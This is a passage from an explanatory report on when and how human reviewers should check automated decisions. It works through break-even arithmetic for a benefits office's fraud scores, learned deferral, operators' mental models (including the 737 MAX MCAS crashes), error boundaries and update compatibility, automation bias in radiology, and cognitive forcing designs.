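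In this trial, then, these judges did better than this score alone, and the score didn't improve their decisions. The score is a simple points formula and the language model dates from 2024 or earlier, so the result doesn't establish how judges would compare with a current system. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), who review the trial in *Man and Machine*, also describe research on 62 judges in which some beat the algorithm by overriding it and others did worse. Those who did better paid attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges, while those who did worse tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which predicted misconduct poorly. An office that uses one average c and one average r could miss differences like these between its own caseworkers.

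### The argument for leaving people out

In an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla wrote that autonomous AI will quite possibly soon provide better care than doctors using AI, and that it could be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they think a doctor who stays in or on the loop to correct a superior AI is likely to make its performance worse.

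Some of them stand to gain if regulators agree. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI primary-care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Emanuel is a partner at a venture firm with a healthcare portfolio, according to *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile opinion piece in The Medical Republic. These interests are a reason to check which studies they picked, but they don't make the central argument, which rests partly on the 2024 meta-analysis, any stronger or weaker.

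That argument closely fits the break-even rule. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* asks readers to imagine a system that diagnoses 90 percent of patients correctly and doctors who diagnose 80 percent correctly. Suppose a doctor's errors are unrelated to the system's and she always follows her own opinion. In every 100 patients, she would fix 8 of the system's 10 mistakes and spoil 18 of its 90 correct diagnoses. To do more good than harm, she would have to override the system only when she had a strong reason, and wrongly reverse fewer than 9 percent of its correct diagnoses, a limit that falls as the system improves.

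Emanuel and his co-authors expect both rates to worsen. They cite research showing that algorithm aversion is strongest among highly trained experts, which keeps r high. They also cite endoscopists whose skills declined after they began using AI in colonoscopies, so c may fall the longer a doctor works with AI. If they are right, doctors' review of a good system becomes less useful every year, and training more doctors to do it won't help much.

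There is a good deal of evidence that AI outperforms people on some tasks. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct final diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 16 percent of a subset of those cases. In a 2023 trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care.

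The usual objection is that AI does well only when someone has already organized the facts into a case description. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 paper in Nature Medicine, notes in its supplementary material that most of the comparisons use simulated or structured cases, which can't establish safety in real care. The doctor and author Robert Wachter made a similar objection to the JAMA essay. Emanuel and Baker-Butler's reply, in Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, cites a study of 461 real patient visits. An AI questioned the patients in an online chat and recommended treatment. Physicians then saw the patients and had access to the AI's recommendations, but their own were worse on average. The study is a strong answer to the objection about prepared case descriptions, but it is weaker evidence about review, because the physicians may not have read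 and weighed the AI's recommendations.

John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). He may be right about what patients want today, but their preferences don't show who gets more cases right.

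The essay's weak point is its inference that a doctor shouldn't review AI diagnoses because AI is better on average. The essay acknowledges that in some studies physicians alone still match or beat AI, including at diagnosing one form of irregular heartbeat and cases with atypical features. A hospital should send those patients to a doctor, even if she would do harm by second-guessing the other diagnoses. Similarly, the benefits office's caseworkers make things worse when they review all 10,000 files, but remove 99 errors when they review the right 2,000.

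### Reasons that have nothing to do with accuracy

A claimant might want a person to decide even if the person will be wrong more often than a model. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, grounds this view in individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without comparison to previous cases or generalisation from them. A model that scores claims by patterns in old claims can't do this however accurate it is, and Binns argues that only human judgement can. Solove and Matsumi (2024) similarly object that automated decisions rely on whatever can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision, but they concede that people often do badly when reviewing an algorithm's output.

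The legal scholar Aziz Huq disagrees in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considers four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the lack of individual consideration in machine decisions, and harmful effects on society at large. He finds that none supports a general right. He would replace it with a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court and which would cover due process, privacy and equality. He thinks fixing a bad instrument often serves claimants better than checking its results one at a time.

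Each side has a counterexample to answer. Under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human decisions, which found far fewer and left more bad pipes in the ground. But Huq himself retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious official looked into it.

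Binns's argument holds only if the reviewer assesses the case individually, as he describes. If a claimant's extra wages are back pay from an old dispute, a caseworker who phones her can learn this and treat the case as an exception. A caseworker with 90 seconds and a score in front of her will compare the file with others she remembers, so she too will be generalising from past cases, but less consistently than a model. Binns also recognises that human judgement can itself create inequity if some people receive more of it than others. Huq gives an example in Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*. If mostly wealthy parents contest their children's correct low grades, and fallible reviewers give in, the process becomes less accurate as well as less fair.

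Huq's position leaves a gap for claimants whose payments have already stopped. Correcting the payroll match after an error does more good than restoring one payment, because it prevents the same mix-up next month, but the claimant still can't pay this month's rent. Huq also says that machines shouldn't decide where there is nothing suitable to predict, or where the decision involves a moral judgement. Both limits may apply to benefit fraud. Fraud depends on intent, which payroll data don't record, and cutting off someone's only income over a late payslip is partly a moral decision. So although Huq includes welfare decisions among those a machine could feasibly make, his own limits would probably keep the decision to suspend payments with a person in many cases.

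Accountability is another reason to keep a person involved. In UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Parsons and Rodman accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. They still want clinicians to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and take responsibility for the outcome. This seems right for treatment, where two patients with the same disease may reasonably want different things. It is a reason for a doctor to decide on treatment, but not for her to check every diagnosis.

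Perceived fairness is a poor guide to when a person should review a decision, because an office could gain public acceptance by adding a reviewer who barely looks at the case. In two experiments with 7,651 participants in total, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants rated algorithms' decisions as less fair than humans' decisions. Having a human review the algorithm's recommendation closed this gap, even when the review was minimal, though the gap closed only partly among Black liberals.

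If the office has a caseworker review every file, it makes 134 more wrong decisions a month than if she reviews only the 2,000 least certain. The break-even calculation gives this difference, but it can't settle whether individual justice is worth the extra errors. Some people will think it is, because a human being considers each claim. That is harder to defend if the caseworker spends her 90 seconds confirming a score. Someone could instead phone every claimant before a suspension and listen to their side, but change the result only if the call reveals a fact the system didn't have. This might serve the purpose better, with fewer errors.

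### Choosing which cases to send

The simplest way to route cases is by confidence. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, Chow (1970) proposed that a pattern-recognition machine pass a case on whenever its estimated chance of being wrong exceeds the loss from passing the case on divided by the loss from an error. If the fraud score is a calibrated probability, a suspension at 81 has a 19 percent chance of being wrong and one at 99 has a 1 percent chance, so a threshold between the two would send the caseworker only the first.

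Chow treated the cost of passing a case on as fixed, whoever received it. With fallible reviewers, the break-even error rate becomes

(r × M + k) / (c × L + r × M)

For a perfect reviewer, with c at 1 and r at 0, this reduces to k / L, which is Chow's threshold. With the office's figures for suspensions, it comes to 2.7 percent. The 8,000 more certain cases have an average error rate of 2.5 percent, but some of them will have a chance of error above 2.7 percent, so the office should review somewhat more than 2,000 files. It should work down the list until the next file isn't worth reviewing, whatever the average error rate of the remaining files.

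All of this relies on the system being uncertain when it is wrong. Suppose a payroll company changes its file format and the software starts reading double wages for 100 honest claimants. Each appears to have declared half of what she earned. This closely matches the usual pattern of fraud, so the model scores them all at 98 and none of them reaches a caseworker. The office now makes 501 errors instead of 401, but its review log looks the same as last month's. Moving the threshold won't help, because caseworkers would have to review thousands of correct decisions before reaching these cases.

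Learned deferral takes account of what the person is good at. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a model on past cases with both the right answer and the expert's answer. They add "defer" to the model's possible outputs and reward the model for deferring when the expert was right. Ideally, it then defers whenever the expert is more likely than the model to be right. It might send handwritten payslips to a caseworker, who reads them easily, and keep self-employed accounts that neither handles well.

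Later researchers have addressed some of the practical problems. Verma and Nalisnick (2022) found that the original method can give badly distorted estimates of how often the expert is right, and proposed a version that corrects this. Tailor and colleagues (2024) built a version that adapts to a new expert from a small sample of her decisions, which matters in an office with staff turnover. Alves and colleagues (2024) added limits on each person's workload and tested the result on fraud detection with simulated analysts. These methods still learn from past cases, so unless earlier files contained the same payroll fault, the model will not have learned to defer the 100 claimants with doubled wages. The training data also have to show how caseworkers decide in the conditions they will face, because someone who judges a file from scratch may do better or worse than someone who sees the system's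 answer first.

A random sample of the confident cases doesn't rely on the model's own estimate of its accuracy, so the office can use it to estimate how often the system fails when its confidence is highest. If the office reviews 400 of the 8,000 confident cases at random, the sample will include about five of the claimants with doubled wages, and the chance that it includes none is under 1 percent. Caseworkers who catch half of the errors would probably spot two or three, and one phone call to the payroll company could then explain the rest. In an ordinary month, though, the confident cases are below break-even, so reviewing 400 of them adds six or seven errors. The office can avoid most of those by having a second caseworker confirm any change.

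The office can also select cases by what the claimant stands to lose. If a wrongful suspension would make someone lose her home, and the office puts that harm at £3,000, the break-even error rate falls to 0.7 percent, and nearly every such case is worth a caseworker's time. Because this rule ignores the score, it also picks up some of the cases that the system got wrong with high confidence. But the rule can easily become too broad. If the office counts every family with children as high-stakes and that brings in 6,000 files, caseworkers will again have only a few minutes for each, and they may no longer catch enough errors to justify the rule.

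Cases that nobody reviews are still fully automated decisions, so the legal limits on such decisions apply even if the office chose the cases sensibly. The law may therefore require a caseworker to review files where, by this arithmetic, she will do more harm than good. The office then can't route those files away from her, so it has to raise c or lower r by changing what she knows about the system and how she works with it.

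## Building the operator's mental model of the system

A caseworker has to know which cases to doubt if she is to catch more of the software's errors without overturning more of its correct decisions. That knowledge is part of her mental model, her working idea of what the system does, on what basis, and when it fails. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) describes mental models as simplified representations that people use to process new information and make predictions. It also cites research in which teams tended to do better when people had a more accurate view of the AI they worked with.

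### What an operator needs to know

A useful mental model should cover the system's inputs, what its developers built it to optimise, where it fails, its current state, and what an intervention will do. A gap in any of these can make an operator miss an error or overturn a correct decision. The model can leave out most of the engineering.

A caseworker needs to know which inputs the software uses. For example, a claimant may upload a payslip showing that her extra wages were back pay, but the software reads only the payroll feed. If the caseworker assumes that the score of 86 already reflects the payslip, she will let the suspension stand. She can also make the opposite mistake. If she doesn't know that the score for another claim already includes two recent changes of bank account, she may count them twice and stop a payment that the software proposed to make.

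Suppose a benefits office gives each claim a "fraud score", but the engineers who built the model had no reliable record of who had committed fraud. They instead trained it to predict which claims would end in a repayment order, and many past orders resulted from mistakes by employers or the office itself. A high score therefore means that a claim resembles earlier overpayments. A caseworker who reads it as near-proof of dishonesty may stop looking for an innocent explanation and suspend an honest person's benefits.

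The software also fails in specific situations. It adds up all the wages a person receives in a calendar month, so someone paid every four weeks appears to earn double in one month each year. A caseworker who knows this checks the dates on the payslips and cancels the suspension. A caseworker who has only noticed that the software is "bad with shop workers" will cancel some justified suspensions of shop workers and approve wrongful suspensions of nurses who are paid every four weeks.

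Even a caseworker who knows all this can be wrong about what the system is doing today. Suppose that on a Friday, to clear a backlog, her office stops requiring her approval and lets decisions take effect unless she objects within 48 hours. Nobody tells her, so she leaves a doubtful file for Monday, and the payment stops on Sunday.

The operator may also find an error and fail to correct it. For example, she presses "clear flag" the day before payday, and the flag disappears. But the stop order had already gone to the bank that morning, and only a separate "release payment" command will recall it. The log records an override, but the claimant gets no money.

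### An automatic function that pilots did not know about

The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It acted while the pilots were flying by hand, whenever a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, and it relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manual or training.

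On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, and all 189 people on board died. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, found that a replacement sensor was miscalibrated by 21 degrees, so MCAS, an automated system that pushes the nose down, activated when it shouldn't have. The captain used a switch on his control column to bring the nose back up, but each time MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later. He did this more than twenty times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small to hold the aircraft up. The KNKT's final report of October 2019 listed the lack of guidance on MCAS as one of nine contributing factors, because it made the right response harder to find.

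Boeing had assumed that pilots didn't need to know about MCAS, because a malfunction would look like a runaway stabiliser and they already had a procedure for that, which was to switch off the electric trim and turn a wheel by hand. A flight the day before the Lion Air crash partly supports this. The same aircraft had the same fault, and that crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, used the cut-out switches and landed safely. But MCAS moved the stabiliser, stopped and then moved it again, which doesn't look much like a runaway. America's National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced a faulty sensor or the other alerts it set off. The tests therefore measured how pilots reacted to a much clearer problem than the one the crew had on the flight that crashed.

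Pilots had instructions by the time an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The crew used the cut-out switches. According to the Ethiopian investigators, the pilots then could not move the stabiliser by hand, and MCAS acted again after electric trim came back on. The investigators' final report named the repeated MCAS inputs as the most probable cause. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, including controlling their speed. On either account, the pilots needed to know both which switch to use and what they would still be able to do after using it at the speed they were flying.

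### Simple and consistent errors are easier to learn

The error boundary is the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. It is different from the office's threshold of 80, which separates suspensions from payments. Much of the research on how people learn error boundaries goes back to *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), which used a game to study how they do so.

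Workers hired online inspected objects on an imaginary assembly line. For each object, an AI called Marvin recommended a label, "defective" or "not defective". The worker could accept the recommendation or press "compute" to get the correct label. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and computing earned nothing. The researchers generated the correct labels at random, so workers couldn't learn to recognise defective objects and could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

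Each version of the game had 25 workers. In the simple version, Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares. In the complex version, it failed on two combinations, such as red squares and small circles. Workers scored higher in the simple version. Scores also generally fell when the objects had more visible features, presumably because each mistake then had more possible explanations.

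The researchers also varied how consistently Marvin failed. In three versions, Marvin was always right outside the problem combination and wrong 100, 85 or 70 percent of the time inside it. Workers' choices improved with practice in all three, though less consistent errors made the pattern harder to learn. In a fourth version, Marvin was wrong 85 percent of the time inside the combination and 15 percent of the time outside it. Only about half of the workers chose the best action in a typical round of this version, and workers' choices hardly improved with practice.

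One worker, for example, learned piecemeal that Marvin failed on small circles. After a costly mistake, she began to override it on small red circles but kept accepting its answers on small blue ones. She then learned about the blue ones too, but later made another mistake on a red one. It took her about 45 rounds to work out that colour didn't matter.

The game gave people unusually good conditions for learning because they saw the result of each choice at once, whereas a caseworker may not hear of an appeal for months, if ever. The researchers also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to filter out spam, which probably excluded some people who had tried to learn the pattern and failed.

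Bansal and colleagues recommend considering the error boundary when choosing a model. If two fraud models are each wrong in 5 percent of cases, the office should prefer the one whose errors its staff can describe. This is sensible, but once someone can describe an error precisely, engineers can often fix it or automatically route those cases to a person. Operators' knowledge of the errors is most valuable before engineers make these changes, and for errors that depend on facts the software doesn't have.

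Real systems may not fail in such neat patterns. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, sorted 4,900 school maths problems by the skill each required and looked for skills on which a language model was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-4o had one such skill, which accounted for 11.2 percent of its errors. The older GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which accounted for 37.6 percent. A user who had learned all these patterns would still have had no warning of most errors. Newer models make different errors, and other ways of grouping the problems might reveal more patterns, but an office shouldn't expect a short list of known failures to cover everything.

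### When a more accurate update makes the team worse

After people have learned which cases a system gets wrong, an update can make it fail on different ones. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose AI predicts with 95 percent accuracy whether a patient will return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 percent accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. She doesn't know this and keeps trusting it on them.

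The researchers tested the idea in a 150-round game with Marvin, whose accuracy rose from 80 to 85 percent after the 75th round. For some workers, the updated Marvin made no new errors. It had failed on blue squares and now failed only on small blue squares. These workers scored higher than they would have without an update. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right, and they scored lower than workers who kept the old, less accurate Marvin.

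The paper proposes a compatibility score for measuring this problem before an update goes live:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors. The researchers tested this on data about reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, comparing a model trained on 200 examples with one trained on 5,000. The second model was better at telling the two outcomes apart in every comparison, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new model was wrong on 60 percent of the cases that the old one had got right. Few offices would be using a model trained on only 200 examples, so their updates may be less disruptive.

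An update with a high compatibility score can still cause more wrong decisions to reach claimants. Suppose an update to the benefits software raises the number of right decisions from 9,500 in 10,000 to 9,700. Of the 300 remaining errors, 240 are in cases that the old version got right, so the compatibility score is 9,260 / 9,500, or 0.97. Caseworkers used to catch half of the old version's 500 errors, leaving 250. If they now catch half of the 60 familiar errors and none of the 240 new ones, 270 errors get through, which is 20 more than before even though the software makes 200 fewer.

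The score doesn't capture this because it gives all cases equal weight, while the damage comes from new errors in cases where operators have learned to trust the system. The paper's definition of "local" compatibility covers only those cases, but using it requires knowing when each operator trusts the system.

Developers can also train for compatibility. Training normally minimises a loss, L, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty:

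new loss = L + λ × D

D is the same loss counted only on cases the old version got right, and λ sets how heavily to penalise new errors there. In the paper's tests, a moderate penalty made updates more compatible and reduced accuracy only slightly, but high compatibility could reduce it considerably. How much accuracy to give up depends on how many decisions people review. Caseworkers have no expectations about the 8,000 confident cases that the benefits office leaves to the software, so only accuracy matters there.

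### What the 2026 experiments add

The 2019 papers dealt with one artificial task and one kind of knowledge, knowing when the AI is wrong. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), little research since then has compared different patterns of AI errors. But three other experiments from 2026 show how people's ideas about a system can mislead them.

Telling people how a system works may not help them oversee it. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, asked 48 people to write a job application letter with an AI assistant and planted a language error in two of every five suggestions. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the assistant generated and filtered its suggestions. The second group understood the system better and rated it easier to use, but their letters contained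 more errors. Of the suggestions they accepted, 22.6 percent had errors, compared with 14.6 percent in the first group.

The explanation may have made people trust the assistant too much, as the researchers suggest, but the evidence is weak. The difference in accepted suggestions was not statistically significant (p = 0.084), and the second group had fewer native English speakers. In a pilot with eight people, the difference went the other way, 11 percent against 22. The study still gives some reason to doubt that a general explanation will improve oversight. Neither video showed people where the assistant was likely to fail, which operators need to know. Explanations shown with a single case are a separate matter that belongs with the design of the review screen.

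People also carry beliefs about an AI from one task to another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 people ten rounds each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 30 percent for grammar, 60 percent for travel and 90 percent for pictures. Participants who rated the AI 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher.

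The researchers treat any carry-over of trust from one ability to another as irrational. That seems too strict, since it is reasonable to expect some connection between two abilities of the same system. Carry-over is still a risk in the benefits office, where a caseworker who has seen the software match thousands of addresses correctly may trust its payroll matching more than she should.

Within each task, people changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose a caseworker thinks the software is right 80 percent of the time and holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen ten cases. After one error, she should lower her estimate to 8 out of 11, or about 73 percent. If she adjusted half as much, she would lower it only to about 76 percent. The experiment didn't include a software update, but people who learn this slowly would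 presumably take a while to notice that a new version had different faults.

The number of errors people see an AI tool make may affect their willingness to use it more than whether those errors are on easy or hard tasks. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five failures. Bids averaged 23 cents when the failures were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, a difference that was not significant.

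The bids responded only weakly to the failures. Someone who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration could have bid up to 45, 35 or 25 cents. Participants may have doubted their own skill, because they had to write their own instructions for the tool, or they may have disliked gambling. But the average bid dropped by only 6 cents when the change in the success rate would have justified a drop of 20. A caseworker who sees the software fail on a simple file may likewise trust it slightly less in general without asking what was special about that file.

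### Teaching failures and testing predictions

If operators learn slowly from experience, and general explanations may not help, the office can teach them about specific failures and check whether they learn to anticipate those failures. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) uses the term "behavior descriptions" for details of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases.

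Stringham and colleagues tested this kind of teaching with 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Participants recorded whether they would use a language model to answer each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and repeated the exercise with the same questions. Eighteen of the 20 got better at anticipating the model's failures, and the average improvement was large. An earlier experiment by Hussein Mozannar and colleagues used much the same material and found no improvement in the accuracy of people's final answers. The two results are compatible because a person can recognise that the model will probably be wrong without knowing the right answer.

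Participants improved on average, but not on every topic. Their success at predicting failures rose from 13 to 87 percent on questions about general facts, but it fell from 64 to 12 percent on moral scenarios and from 50 to 8 percent on machine learning. They seem to have applied some descriptions to questions that didn't really fit them. The study reused the same questions and had no comparison group that went without the teaching, so practice may explain part of the gain.

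The benefits office could adapt the method as follows.

1. Collect known failures from appeals, complaints and random checks, and sort them into groups. Stringham and colleagues rank groups by coverage, the share of all the system's errors that fall in the group, and by error ratio, the number of wrong outputs in the group for each right one. Their cut-off of 0.5 is too high for this office. By the break-even rule, review does more good than harm once the error ratio exceeds r / c, which is 0.06 with the office's figures.
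2. Teach each failure with cases from both sides of the boundary. For people with four-weekly paydays, show a month with two paydays, where the software fails, and a month with one, where it doesn't.
3. Give the caseworker files she hasn't seen, without the software's output. Ask her what it will recommend, whether it will be right, and why.
4. Show her the answers and score her predictions separately for each kind of case.
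5. Repeat the teaching and the test after every update, including changes to thresholds and data sources. Run the old and new versions on the same past files to find the cases where one is right and the other wrong.

The test should include extra cases that the software got wrong, and the score should not be the plain percentage of correct predictions. The software is right in 95 percent of cases, so a caseworker who never expected an error would score 95 percent on an ordinary sample. In this example, the software was wrong in 20 of 40 files.

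| Kind of case | Software wrong | Errors she predicted | Software right | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payday every four weeks | 8 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Payroll record of a namesake | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Back pay | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Nothing unusual | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 20 | 4 |

She predicted 60 percent of the errors and raised false alarms on 20 percent of the right outputs. The difference, 40 points, is her score. Someone who always expected an error, or never did, would score zero. The rows are more useful than the total because they show she has learned about four-weekly paydays but needs more teaching on back pay. With only 20 errors in the test, her true prediction rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 percent, so managers shouldn't use one test to rank caseworkers.

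She should also not override a decision just because she expects it to be wrong. If she did equally well on 10,000 ordinary files, she would expect an error in 300 of the 500 that were decided wrongly and in 1,900 of the 9,500 that were decided correctly, so only about one in seven of her suspicions would be justified. A suspicion is a good reason to open the payslips or phone the claimant, but she would do great harm if she reversed every decision she doubted.

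Suppose an update fixes the four-weekly payday problem and changes nothing else. Its compatibility score is a perfect 1 because it introduces no new errors. But if nobody tells the caseworker, she will keep expecting the old failure, and her seven correct predictions of it will become false alarms. She now predicts 5 of the 12 remaining errors and raises false alarms on 11 of the 28 correct outputs, so her score falls from 40 points to about 2. The office therefore has to teach her which errors have been fixed as well as which are new, or she may keep overturning decisions that the software now gets right.

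## Presenting a case so that the operator judges it independently

A caseworker who knows that the software miscounts four-weekly wages can still approve a wrongful suspension. If her screen opens with "score 86, suspend" and the payslips are two clicks away, she may not see the pay dates that would remind her of the error. The office therefore has to decide what she sees and in what order.

### How far people follow wrong advice

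*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a rating for each image and presented it as an AI system's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

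| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This early result doesn't measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers didn't compare the readers with radiologists working without AI, so some of the images may have been hard to read. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make. This high error rate could bias the result in either direction. For example, readers who saw so many wrong suggestions had more chance to become suspicious than a radiologist whose system is rarely wrong.

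Later studies did compare readers with and without AI, and one shows that a missing alert can mislead people, as a false one can. In that study, described by Sánchez, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases while a device tracked their eyes. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked at those cancers less often and for less time when they had AI.

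*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* examined how false alarms affected nine readers of brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Experience seems to help, but nine readers are too few to show that it gives full protection. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment did much worse when the advice was wrong.

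Training may not be enough either. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had each completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases. One group received language-model advice with serious errors in three of the cases, and reasoned less accurately than the group that received the unaltered advice. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the training reduced the effect of the errors.

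AI can still improve results overall. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. But a tool that raises the average result can also make its own errors harder to catch, which should worry an office that employs caseworkers to correct errors.

### Which evidence to show

The caseworker needs evidence that could contradict the software. If the payroll total, the fraud score and the chart of "excess earnings" on a screen all come from the same payroll feed, an error in that feed will make all three wrong, even though the case looks well documented. Payslips, the claimant's own note and the details that link her to the payroll record can expose the error.

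People may have such evidence and still not use it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) showed 105 physicians 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI label described half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were false, because in both groups 70 percent recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. The physicians chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

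They gave the drug to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 percent of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both. In a second experiment, 118 physicians tried a drug that had no effect, since 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. They rated it 67.6 and 47.2.

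The wording may have inflated these ratings, since someone who took "effectiveness" to mean the recovery rate among treated patients would have answered 70. But that can't explain why the physicians rated two identical groups differently. Their own treatment choices probably contributed to the difference, because a physician who treated 89 percent of the first group saw only about three of its 30 patients go untreated. Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that deferring to the label may have been reasonable, since the disease was unfamiliar and the physicians had no information about how well the AI had been tested.

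The physicians had to keep a tally of 60 outcomes in their heads. A benefits screen can make the comparison for the caseworker by showing each payroll entry beside the matching payslip, with the dates and weeks worked. This seems likely to help, though the experiment didn't test it.

### Before or after the operator's own judgement

An experiment in Sánchez's review found that wrong advice does similar damage when physicians think it comes from a human expert. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review published by the French data protection regulator, discusses a similar result and suggests that people may follow advice because they had no chance to form a view first. Cognitive forcing procedures give operators that chance by making them think about the case independently, for example by judging it before they see the system's answer.

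In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs made others choose first and then revise, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

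When the AI was wrong, participants who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64 percent of the time and picked the right ingredient 8 percent of the time. With forcing, participants followed it 48 percent of the time and were right 27 percent of the time. People working without AI got 49 percent of the same questions right, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

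Forcing barely changed overall accuracy, which was 56 percent without it and 57 percent with it. Participants' catch rate rose from 8 to 27 percent, but these figures imply that their false reversal rate, the share of good advice they rejected, also rose, from about 28 to 33 percent. Only one suggestion in four was wrong, so the two changes nearly cancel out.

The same changes would make the benefits office's decisions less accurate if it used forcing on every file. Its software is wrong in 5 percent of cases, so in every 100 files caseworkers would catch about one more error but turn about five more right decisions into wrong ones. Forcing looks better for the least certain suspensions, because 15 percent of them are wrong and the office counts a wrongful suspension as four times as harmful as a fraudulent payment. For these files, it would prevent about £23 of harm per file and cause about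 £8.50, before counting the caseworker's extra time. These figures only illustrate the trade-off, because they are based on results from amateurs judging meals, and the one-point difference in overall accuracy could be chance.

Staff may not choose the screen that works best. When the AI was wrong, participants tended to do worst with the designs they trusted and preferred most. Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, their success rate on the whole task rose from 2 to 11 percent, compared with a rise from 3 to 6 percent for everyone else. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the right ingredient to replace, so the difference may come mostly from choosing its replacement.

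### The heart-sound trial

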